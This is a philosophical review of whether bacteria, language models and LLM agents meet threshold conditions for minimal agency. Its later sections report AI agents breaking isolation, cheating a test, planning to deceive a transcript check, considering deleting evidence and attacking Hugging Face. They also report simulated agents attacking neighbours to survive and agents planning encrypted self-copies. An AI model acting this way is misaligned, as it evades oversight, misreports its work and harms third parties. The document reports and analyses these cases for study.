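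Observer-dependence therefore returns, but in a weaker form than the one that leads to a regress. The observer chooses how to describe the bacterium and may choose badly, but the bacterium's processes depend on one another whether or not anyone describes them. The John Templeton Foundation's *Bayesian agents in a physical world*, a description of a research project on interpreting physical systems as agents, takes a similar position. It holds that people have some choice, since several interpretations may fit the same system, but that some systems cannot consistently be interpreted as agents.

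### Attempts to measure the conditions

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a six-step test for closure. Researchers would state which behaviour, boundary and period they are studying, identify the lasting structures that channel faster processes, and diagram how these structures depend on one another and on anything outside the boundary. They would then disturb one structure at a time to see whether it matters, check whether the system restores it, and repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries and timescales. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that no single disturbance can establish closure, because a clumsy intervention may damage many things at once and make unrelated parts seem to depend on one another.

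They also propose a Semantic Closure Index, which covers the parts of a system that connect signals to their effects, such as the machinery with which a cell reads its genes. Each part's weight reflects how much it matters for the system's survival. The index is the share of the total weight held by parts that the system maintains itself and that make a difference when someone disturbs them. If three parts have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the cell maintains the first two, the index is 0.8. If a technician took over maintaining the part with weight 5, the index would fall to 0.3.

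This gives degrees of closure but does not specify how much is enough. Each part still counts as either internal or external, so the yes-or-no question remains for each part. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also recommend an evidence profile, which scores each constraint from 0 to 1 without combining the scores into a single verdict. These scores measure how well the evidence supports a claim of closure, not how closed the system is. A score of 0.5 might mean that a part is only half self-maintained, or that nobody has done the right experiment yet.

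For sensing and action, they suggest measuring how much a system's sensing helps predict its later actions, and how much its actions help predict its later sensing. They point out that an engineered control system could score highly, so the measure is informative only alongside evidence that the system maintains its own sensors and controls. They present all of these measures as a first step, not a complete experimental programme.

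Other researchers have tried to find an agent's boundary by calculation. Integrated information, a quantity from Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, measures how far a system constrains itself as a whole. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) argue that agents need causal borders, and that integrated information can be greatest at the level of a system's large-scale states rather than its smallest parts. If so, the calculation could show which grouping of parts is the individual without anyone choosing it in advance.

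*Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) tested a measure of this kind on a simple model with two regions, an "agent" and an "environment". Only the agent region had connections to itself. The agent region's integrated information depended on the strength of those connections, while the combined system's depended on the connections to and from the environment. The dominant unit was the agent in some cases and the combined system in others. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) presents the same approach as a way to measure the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues describe.

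The calculation can correct the modeller's labels, which is encouraging. But a boundary based on integration may not be the one threshold theorists want. Parts can strongly influence one another without keeping one another in existence, as in an electronic circuit, which would last for years unused.

Different measures can also disagree. In Karl Friston's free energy principle, free energy is roughly a measure of how badly a system's model fits what the system senses. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) compared free energy with integrated information in simple artificial agents that learned to interact with their surroundings. Lower free energy went with higher integrated information, but the relationship was weak in some cases and stronger in agents with larger models. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that candles, pendulums and power grids may all fit the kind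 of statistical description Friston's approach uses, so fitting it does not show that a system maintains itself.

*First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023) sorts the available definitions into those based on prediction, causes and relations, and describes the first group as placing agency "in the eye of the beholder". A later review, *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* (Baltieri and Suzuki), examines how well such approaches capture the three conditions. It considers when a system behaves as if it were an agent, whereas the conditions concern what the system is. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, none of the theories in that review meets all three conditions.

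That paper, published in 2026, proposes a two-level model as a solution. The lower level contains continuously changing quantities, such as the states of neurons, the body and the surroundings. The upper level contains a list of symbols that specifies equations for the lower level to satisfy. One equation might require that two operations, X and Y, give the same result in either order (XY = YX). The difference between the two sides is an error, and feedback adjusts the lower level to reduce it. A separate law at the upper level occasionally changes the list, which gives the system a new equation to satisfy and starts a new action. The paper identifies this law with the "I" that initiates the agent's actions.

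The paper claims that the model meets all three conditions, but changes at least one of them. It deliberately sets aside how a system determines its own boundary, and counts individuality as satisfied because the initiator of action lies inside the system. A robot whose owner repairs it could meet this version of the condition. For normativity, the model generates targets for feedback, but the paper acknowledges that it is not yet clear how the system itself could determine "meaningful" goals.

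The asymmetry depends on keeping the list separate from the lower-level quantities. But a real machine has to store that list in physical memory. A modeller who included the memory among the lower-level quantities could apparently describe the whole machine with one set of laws, and the upper level would lose its special role. Barandiaran and colleagues reported much the same difficulty in 2009.

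### What Levin's phase transitions leave in dispute

Levin describes a continuum with "phase transitions that ramp up novel capabilities", so he allows that some changes along it are more than small differences of degree. Water, for example, can warm smoothly until it boils and starts to behave quite differently. Levin could accept the closing of a self-sustaining loop as one of these transitions without giving up his view, because he would say that some simpler capacity was there beforehand.

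Threshold theorists can also concede that there are intermediate cases. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow for "proto-agential" precursors that lack full closure, and they deny that agency has to appear all at once. Their example is a virus, which cannot by itself regenerate what it needs to continue but takes part in agent-like processes inside a host cell.

Given both concessions, the two sides could agree about when a loop becomes self-sustaining and what each system can learn or do. They would still disagree about a gene network that researchers could train but that could not maintain itself. Levin would take the training as evidence that the network already has a little agency. A threshold theorist could accept that the network learns but deny that it is an agent, because nothing it learned would count as a success or failure for the network itself. More training experiments would not settle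 the disagreement, since both sides already expect the training to work.

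## Do current AI systems meet the conditions?

A large language model, or LLM, raises the same disagreement as the trainable gene network, on a much larger scale. It has learned a great deal from training, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Anyone asking whether such a system is an agent first has to say which system they mean, because names like "ChatGPT" refer to several different things.

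### Five candidates

- The trained weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and then fixes. They exist as a file and do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A running conversation is one use of the weights. The model takes in the text so far, produces the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats the process.
- An LLM agent is a model connected to memory, tools and a control loop, so that it can carry out a task over many steps.
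- A team is a number of LLM agents that exchange messages and divide up work.
- The company trains the models, runs the computers and pays for the electricity.

These candidates have different properties. A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, while an LLM agent's notes change as it works. A company replaces its own staff and equipment, but its models don't replace their own parts. It would be a mistake to attribute both the company's self-maintenance and the LLM agent's initiative to "the AI" and conclude that a single thing meets every condition.

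Xabier Barandiaran, who helped formulate the three conditions, and Lola Almendros apply them to LLMs in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They admit that it is hard to say what the system is in an LLM. It could be the text as the model processes it, the model's fixed sequence of operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

### The conditions applied to a language model

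They conclude that an LLM fails the individuality and normativity conditions and meets the asymmetry condition only in part.

An LLM does not produce or sustain itself. People build it and maintain the machines it runs on. Its activity doesn't even affect it directly, since answering a question leaves the weights unchanged. The weights persist whether or not the model is running.

A running conversation is a better candidate than the weights because it contains a loop. Each token depends on the text before it and becomes part of the text that the next token depends on. But the definition requires processes that would run down without one another. When a conversation stops, the text remains, and someone can load it a year later and continue it. The loop also depends on weights and hardware that it does nothing to maintain.

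An LLM agent's memory may support something that partly resembles a habit. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. An LLM controls each character, and a "memory stream" records what the character does. The model periodically summarises these records. If a character has often done things connected with music, the summary might be "I like music", which makes further musical activities more likely. This resembles the self-reinforcing habits in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot, except that a sentence in a memory file doesn't need exercise to survive. It stays there until someone deletes it, even if newer entries reduce its influence.

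LLMs do not meet the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for them when they make errors. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the words that came next, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the difference. Developers choose that function, and a wrong answer does not bring a trained model any closer to breaking down. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but does not detect them otherwise.

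Barandiaran and Almendros accept that LLM output usually looks purposeful. An LLM learns from texts people wrote for a purpose, and further training keeps its answers within limits people find acceptable. They therefore call LLMs "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but deny that LLMs act with purpose, because an LLM does not care whether it achieves a goal.

As for asymmetry, a bare model produces nothing until it receives a prompt. The prompt and the weights then determine its output, apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to rely on notes. But a model's output becomes part of its next input, so the model partly determines what it will respond to. Engineers strengthen this effect by adding longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and communication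 with other agents. With these extensions, Barandiaran and Almendros say, an LLM can partly escape its reactive character by changing the conditions that shape its later output.

They still deny that an extended LLM is an agent, arguing that it is not an individual and has no norms. So once an LLM agent can change its own circumstances, the asymmetry condition gives little independent reason to deny that it is an agent, and the argument against its agency depends on the other two conditions.

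### The interlocutor automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros also reject the popular description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns from their training data with some randomness. They think it underestimates what LLMs can do and is unfair to parrots, which are living agents. Their own term is *interlocutor automaton*. An automaton carries out complicated sequences of operations without supervision but does not set its own norms. An interlocutor can be a conversation partner or a go-between. ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks", is both, since it gives people access to a vast body of writing by talking to them.

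This description relies on a distinction between operations and actions. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to some end state, whereas an action follows the agent's own norms. Barandiaran and Almendros use "task" for anything that a machine can do as an operation and a person can do as an action, such as summarising an article. This lets them say that an LLM writes and converses without conceding that it acts. In their view, the user's experience of conversation is genuine because people readily fill in an absent partner. People also do this when they imagine talking to a friend, but a chatbot's replies come from outside the user.

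The term "interlocutor automaton" suits a chatbot better than a team of LLM agents that mostly message one another. No person is there to supply the missing partner, yet the messages still get work done. Barandiaran and Almendros partly allow for this when they say that LLMs can give commands to themselves and to other LLMs in ordinary language. "Automaton" may still be the right word for such systems, but calling them interlocutors explains less than it does for a chatbot.

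### Agents that run for days

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running tens of thousands of LLM agents on a test of hacking ability. It meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what they did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Over about five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Most of their larger projects were attempts to cheat on the test, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

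The agents were organised. One of them took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work in turn. They adopted conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help the "collective", and "recruiters" pressured agents whose computing budgets were running low to volunteer. METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and warns that these systems may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

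Several of Barandiaran and Almendros's premises are now out of date. They cited benchmark results from 2023 to 2025 in which LLMs scored far below people on agentic tasks, and they worried that errors would build up with nobody to correct them. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, and 200 steps less than 2% of the time. But agents that ran for days in July 2026 built shared tools and broke into a company's servers, so they must have recovered from many of their errors. They still made some large ones, such as spending much of their effort trying to deceive a transcript check that OpenAI had never put in place.

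An LLM agent with stored notes has lasting state, even though the weights alone still do not. When a reset wiped one agent's recent memory, its messages on the board remained. Agents can also now notice a mistake without being asked. One wrote, "We just poisoned ourselves by querying exact full string", meaning that it had seen an answer in a way it expected to be disqualifying. It then considered deleting the record.

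The asymmetry condition also looks different, because some agents replaced part of the software that carried out their own commands. In Barandiaran and colleagues' equations for modulation, this is a change in p, the conditions of the interaction, that came from the state of the system. If an LLM agent counts as a system at all, it can modulate its interactions.

None of this affects the argument about self-maintenance, which does not depend on performance. OpenAI started the agents and supplied their computing power, and more agents joined the board as OpenAI launched new batches. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity on the board then fell sharply. METR thinks an outside process probably stopped the runs.

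The agents that risked their own runs resemble the honeybee that dies defending her colony. The agents shared information and maintained some common tools, but unlike bees in a colony, they did not produce one another or keep one another running. A bacterium that reaches sugar can also keep going because it succeeded, whereas an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so success would have stopped it just as running out of budget would.

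The company is the only candidate that might sustain itself. Its models bring in money, which pays for the staff and computers that keep the models running. If that makes the company an agent, a model is at most one of its working parts, as a flagellum is part of a bacterium.

### Who sets the standard

The July agents had a standard of success, a passing score, but it came from the test. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) offers two questions for comparing AI methods: whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the system or from outside.

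| Method | How the system's performance is assessed | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | An outside signal compares its answers with correct ones | The people who label the data |
| Control system | The system continually compares its present state with a target | Whoever sets the target |
| Reinforcement learning | The system learns how much reward its behaviour brings over time | Whoever defines the reward |

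A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 degrees registers an error of 3, and it can register at any moment whether the error is shrinking. It cannot register that a temporary setback would be worthwhile. Reinforcement learning can take this into account because it adds up rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose one route gives a robot a reward of 5 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing for two steps and then 10. If γ is 0.9, the first route is worth 5 and the second 8.1, so the robot learns to take the second. If γ is 0.5, the second route is worth only 2.5, so the robot learns to take the first.

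The robot can therefore learn from experience whether its behaviour was good, judged by its consequences. Rafiee and Sutton think this captures an important part of normativity. But the designer chose the rewards and the value of γ, and with different choices the same behaviour would have been a failure.

More independent learning does not by itself change this. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, discuss AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and got better as its developers removed human input. It found its own way of evaluating positions, but the rules of the game still defined winning. Some researchers reward a system for improving its ability to predict or control its surroundings, which leads it to explore without a specific task, but the researchers have still decided that learning counts as success. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no AI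 method yet has norms that arise from the system's own organisation.

Rafiee and Sutton group LLMs with supervised learning because LLMs imitate human text and, they say, cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. This is too simple for current models. Barandiaran and Almendros describe further training in which a second model scores each step of an LLM's reasoning or ranks several attempts at the same problem. LLMs trained this way can check and revise their work as they go. This changes the answer to Rafiee and Sutton's question about self-evaluation, but not to their question about where the criteria come from, since developers decide what the second model rewards.

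### Goals from training and goals from evolution

Animals did not choose their basic goals either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil write that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". If a cheetah's hunger is its own even though evolution produced it, then it is not obvious why a goal produced by training should belong to someone else.

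A goal can belong to an animal even if a person deliberately selected for it. People have bred sheepdogs to herd, but when a dog rounds up a flock, nobody thinks the breeder is herding. Developers choose what to train AI systems for, whereas evolution chooses nothing, but this difference alone doesn't show that the systems' goals aren't their own.

Ruth Millikan's account, which bases norms on natural selection, does not clearly separate organisms from trained AI systems. Training is not quite selection, because the algorithm adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among competing individuals. Still, it strengthens some dispositions because of their effects, so a defender of Millikan's approach could argue that a trained model has functions much as a heart does.

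Barandiaran and Egbert avoid the comparison by making norms depend on a system's present organisation, so being shaped by evolution or training isn't enough to give a system norms. The test is how failure affects the system now. A cheetah that never catches anything starves, while a model that never answers correctly stays intact until someone deletes or retrains it. Withdrawing a model because it performs badly doesn't give it a norm of its own, just as throwing out a broken coffee machine doesn't give the machine one.

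This answer works for hunger, but many animal goals have little to do with survival. A well-fed cat that misses a mouse is no worse off, and mating kills the male *Antechinus*. A threshold theorist can say that these goals belong to the animals because the animals are already self-maintaining individuals. In that case, an LLM agent's goals fail to be its own mainly because it is not an individual of this kind, and much less because they came from training. Someone who doubts that all agents must be individuals in the same way then has little reason to deny that the LLM agent's goals are its own.

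### Accounts that reach other verdicts

Functionalists identify mental states by what they do, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that LLMs can "comfortably" count as agents on one functionalist approach, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a more detailed case for "language agents" like the characters in Smallville. Their main question is whether life can go well or badly for such systems, but they first ask whether the systems have beliefs and desires.

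On a widely held view, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. One Smallville character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. The goal was a sentence in its memory that played the role of a desire by shaping what the character did in many different conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a system has beliefs and desires according to the main theories based on dispositions to act, or on how an observer could best interpret behaviour. It may not have them according to theories that require conscious experience. On one of these, a system without experience could be only a borderline believer. Another defines desire by a disposition to feel pleasure, so a system without experience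 could have no desires.

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, a language agent might count as an agent on the standard theory of action, which explains actions by beliefs and desires, yet fail the threshold for *minimal* agency. A bacterium would pass that threshold but not count as an agent on the standard theory. Minimal agency would then not be a prerequisite for more sophisticated agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that the sentence in the file is not the system's own desire, but this returns the argument to whether the system is an individual.

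The philosopher Luciano Floridi counts systems like ChatGPT as agents without attributing any beliefs to them. According to van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, he holds that they can act successfully without needing to understand, and calls them "intelligence-free" agents. He and J. W. Sanders had earlier defined an agent as something that is part of an environment and initiates a change in it, and they accepted that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause" or "force". Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase and say that LLMs are better described as collective intelligence without agency, because their abilities come from what many people have written.

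Van Lier also argued in 2023 that an LLM could produce meaningful text only together with a user who wrote good prompts and corrected the results, so the agent was a collaboration between the two. That was a fair description of early chatbots, but it does not fit agents that work for days after a single set of instructions.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil keep the idea of a threshold but do not require an agent to be alive or conscious. On their account, three things must always influence an agent's actions and goals: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (a set of possible behaviours that it can extend), and its environment. The agent's actions must change all three in turn, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, capuchin monkeys learn from others to crack open food with stones and may then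 try to open all sorts of objects.

In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that LLMs were "not agents yet". The Smallville characters met their conditions, but only inside a simulation. Coscientist, an LLM system that designed and ran real chemistry experiments, had a fixed set of four modules and returned to its starting state after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's access to the world, and expected a system to qualify before long. The agents of July 2026 seem to meet the conditions. They used their own and others' notes, built new tools, acted on real computers, and took on projects that nobody had assigned them at the start. These projects may still count even if they were only means to a passing score, since the monkey's new goals also grew out of its search for food.

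*E. coli*, however, fails their test. They say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but respond according to the dispositions of their kind rather than what they have learned as individuals. One threshold therefore admits the bacterium and excludes LLM agents, while the other does the opposite. Neither side can defend its threshold just by saying there must be a line somewhere.

Chai and Railton prefer to describe agents by several capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both score low overall. An LLM agent scores far higher on planning, though people still set most of its goals. Chai and Railton deny agency to a grain of sand in a current. Levin's continuum includes simpler systems than theirs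 does, and he would judge an LLM agent partly by whether training and argument change its behaviour.

| Account | *E. coli* swimming towards sugar | An LLM agent that works for days |
|---|---|---|
| The three conditions | An agent, to the extent that its metabolism guides it | Not an agent |
| Functionalist theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss | Depends on the theory | Has beliefs and desires, on most of them |
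| Floridi | An agent | An agent without intelligence |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Not an agent | Probably an agent |
| Chai and Railton | Presumably an agent with a low profile | An agent with a higher profile, whose goals come mostly from others |

This kind of profile is more useful than a single verdict for deciding what a system can safely do. But it cannot refute the three conditions, because their defenders can accept every score and still say that the LLM agent has no stake in the outcome.

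### Harm without agency

A system that fails the threshold can still be dangerous. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) take one of the strictest views, that only cells have minimal agency and that any apparent agency in a machine comes from the people who made it. They still warn that AI could have "nefarious consequences" and support regulating how people design and use it.

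Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that LLMs' lack of genuine agency might be "an intended safety feature", since a system that could create its own norms might revolt. But a system doesn't need its own norms to do what its developers have forbidden. The agents in July recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but hundreds joined in because they expected it to help them and their "peers" get a passing score. OpenAI had set that standard but had not intended the agents to pursue it this way.

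Passing a threshold would not make a system trustworthy either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that systems with only agent-like qualities need fail-safes, whereas people could let LLMs act unsupervised if LLMs were agents "like us". That would require LLMs to be rational and moral agents, which is far more than Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold tests for. The July agents probably pass that threshold, yet they clearly needed fail-safes.

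Chai and Railton explain why people have only limited control over a system even when they set its goals. A passenger in a driverless car chooses the destination, but the car has to make decisions on the way too quickly to consult anyone. An LLM agent that receives a goal and works out its own plan has the same kind of freedom, with many more means to choose from, whether or not it has anything at stake.

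## Artificial systems that must keep themselves running

Ordinary LLM agents lose nothing of their own when they fail. Some researchers have tried to change this by giving an AI system a limited supply of energy or money, deducting from that supply when it acts, and stopping it when the supply runs out. The system must obtain more to keep running, much as a bacterium must find sugar.

### Agents that avoid death in a simulation

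In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed LLM agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it reaches an energy source. The program removes any agent that runs out of energy. At each step, an agent receives a description of its surroundings, its energy level and its latest notes, and chooses what to do. In the full version, it can also reproduce, send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers told the agents these rules, including that an agent without energy would "die", but did not tell them to try to survive.

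In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of energy anywhere. The researchers then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, they told an agent to collect treasure within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and they warned the agent that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows the results for eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024 or 2025.

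| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure by a safe route | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
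| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

All these percentages could come from only six trials of each kind, so small differences between models mean little. The results also don't suggest a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to walk into the poison, but it gave energy to its neighbour in 83% of trials even though its own energy was running out.

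Refusing the poison doesn't show that an agent valued survival above its task, since a dead agent cannot collect treasure. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to their training. People's writing about decisions contains a lot of reasoning about how to survive, and a model that learns to predict such writing seems to learn the reasoning too.

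### Six agents with a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved from a simulated world to the internet. By mid-June 2026 they had been running six LLM agents there for about twelve weeks, and the experiment was continuing. Each agent has a long-term memory and can use websites, write software and receive payments, but nobody assigns it a task. Each call to the underlying model reduces the agent's budget, and the researchers treat an empty budget as death.

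An OpenLife agent cannot change the weights of its model, but it can rewrite the text files that describe who it is and how it should act. The model reads these files at the start of each session, so each session partly shapes the next. Agents can also choose how often they wake up, and each waking costs money. Early on, the first agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

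The agents published essays, composed music and built websites. One of them accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it. The agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also devised an emergency plan in which the group would confirm that an agent's host computer had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere.

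The agents were much less successful at supporting themselves. The researchers gave them a starting balance of $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, the first money an agent had earned on its own. This was less than 1% of what the researchers had paid out since 9 May. Masumori and colleagues conclude that LLMs are much better at solving problems people give them than at finding the problems they need to solve to persist.

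The agents became more active on their own initiative, but the need to cover their own costs may not be the reason. The researchers built OpenLife on software that instructed agents not to pursue self-preservation. In late April they removed that instruction and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity rose steeply afterwards, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. They do not claim that OpenLife has closure or is autopoietic.

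### A network tied to a secret key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, starts with individuality. The agent is a small neural network whose history is stored on a test version of Solana, a public blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it). A formula turns a secret key into the network's 416 weights, without training. Every time the network updates its state, a program on the blockchain checks a signature made with the key, and also a proof that the weights are still the registered ones. The proof does not reveal the key. If someone substitutes other weights, the program rejects the update.

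This guarantees that the same network is acting throughout, but a bacterium is an individual in a different sense. It stays distinct by rebuilding itself, whereas the key would still identify the network if it never ran again. The key's holder could also register the same network under another program, giving one identity two separate histories. Suzuki accepts this limit and claims individuality only in the sense of being identifiable and persisting under a key.

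The longest timed run covered 166 updates in 2.36 days, with two restarts of the software that hosts the network. In a later run of 168 updates, the blockchain program charged the agent 10,000 units of currency per update and would have blocked further updates once the balance fell to 10 million. The balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million, leaving enough for 32 more updates. The agent earned nothing, the test currency is worthless, and other people can top up the account. The network doesn't respond to its falling balance. Another version has an internal "energy" level that it is meant to keep steady, but Suzuki leaves connecting this to the account for later work.

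Suzuki therefore treats the charge as an economic precondition for continuing. Suzuki says that an "externally wired halt-condition" does not give the agent a norm of its own. To have one, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm.

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of its interactions? | Does it have norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami's simulated agents | No, the simulation program creates and maintains them | Partly, their choices change what they meet next, but the program prompts every step | No, the programmers decided that zero energy means death |
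| OpenLife agents | Not yet, they rewrite their own descriptions but do not sustain the processes they run on | Yes, they start projects, contact people and change when they wake | Not yet, the researchers set the budget rule and supply nearly all the money |
| Suzuki's blockchain agent | Only in the sense that its key identifies it | Weakly, in one version its output shapes a request that a cooperative partner answers | No, it stops when its balance is too low but does nothing to prevent this |

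### Acting to survive and having something to lose

Behaviour aimed at survival and a need to survive can each occur without the other. An actor who crawls across a stage begging for water is not thirsty, and a person on hunger strike does nothing to get food, although her body will fail without it. The three conditions require a norm based on the need rather than the behaviour.

Adding one sentence with the word "game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, although the energy rules had not changed. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore have reflected "genuine survival instincts" and not strategic play. But the drop is equally consistent with the model continuing whatever kind of story its instructions suggest. People also behave differently when they think they are playing a game, so the change does not by itself show that the attacks were an act. However,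 a person's need for food does not depend on whether she thinks she is in a game.

To find out whether a system has a norm of its own, an investigator should therefore ask what would happen if the system did nothing. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, the program would delete the agent, because the programmers wrote a rule to do so. Without that rule, an agent with no energy could carry on as before. A starving bacterium would die without any such rule, because its parts decay unless its metabolism replaces them.

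Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, use a broader standard. They count an artificial system as precarious if it regulates the conditions it needs to continue, its own actions can be partly responsible for worsening those conditions, and changes in the conditions affect its later behaviour. By this standard, Masumori and Ikegami's agents are precarious.

Chen and Chen also built a simulated agent whose health declines and that depends on partners to protect it. The agent learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to help. In one version, damage lasts and death is final, while in another the program restores the agent's health before each new encounter. The agent learned to influence its partners in both versions, but what it said affected its future health only in the first. The design almost guarantees this result, since restoring the agent's health erases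 any effect its words had on that health. The experiment still clearly shows that an agent can learn to ask for help even when its future doesn't depend on getting it. Chen and Chen acknowledge that self-production, with norms that come from the system's own organisation, is a stronger standard than the one their agent meets.

### Does running out of money count?

When an OpenLife agent's money runs out, its model and the computers it uses remain intact, but the agent may not have survived. *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (Gershenson, 2009) adapts Stuart Kauffman's thought experiment of putting an organism in a blender. All its molecules are still there, but the organism is gone because its organisation is gone. If an LLM agent is a continuing activity rather than a set of parts, it could likewise end while every part survives.

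Getting its money from other people does not by itself stop an agent from being precarious. A bacterium in a laboratory dish is precarious even though it depends on someone to supply its sugar. An OpenLife agent also really needs money, at least where it uses a commercial model, because the company that runs the model charges for it.

But an agent with an empty account keeps its organisation, unlike the organism in the blender. Its memories and self-descriptions remain in storage, and a payment would let it continue. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of recovery. Each agent spends energy on every token it generates, and larger models spend more. Generating a thousand tokens uses 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion, while a correct answer to an easy question earns 200. An agent with no energy shuts down,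 but a gift from another agent revives it. Some agents gave away so much to revive others that they shut down themselves. Hansen and colleagues say they use the word "survival" only as an analogy.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent "mortal" only if it can reach states from which no outside reset can restore it. By that standard, an agent has not died if a payment can restart it.

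Being able to stop and restart a system does not by itself show that the system has nothing to lose. Clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them years later, and nobody concludes that embryos have nothing to lose. Gershenson similarly asks whether a protocell would really have died if chemists could rebuild it with the same organisation.

At body temperature, an embryo whose metabolism stops soon falls apart, which is why it has to be frozen. A stopped OpenLife agent stays intact without a freezer. Its software prunes old memories while it runs, but the pruning stops when the agent does. A cell is precarious because it keeps decaying after its maintenance ends.

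Running out of money is therefore not enough for precariousness in OpenLife, but it could be in another system. If an agent rented storage for the only copy of its memories, and the provider erased them after a month without payment, failing to earn would destroy what made it that particular agent. A strict defender of the three conditions could still object that the provider would be destroying the agent, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart on its own.

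### Real and simulated self-maintenance

People disagree about whether software can maintain itself or only simulate doing so. If self-maintenance is a pattern of processes that depend on one another, software can have it, just as software can play chess. If it requires a system to rebuild itself from matter and energy, a program can only simulate it, as it can simulate a rainstorm without producing rain.

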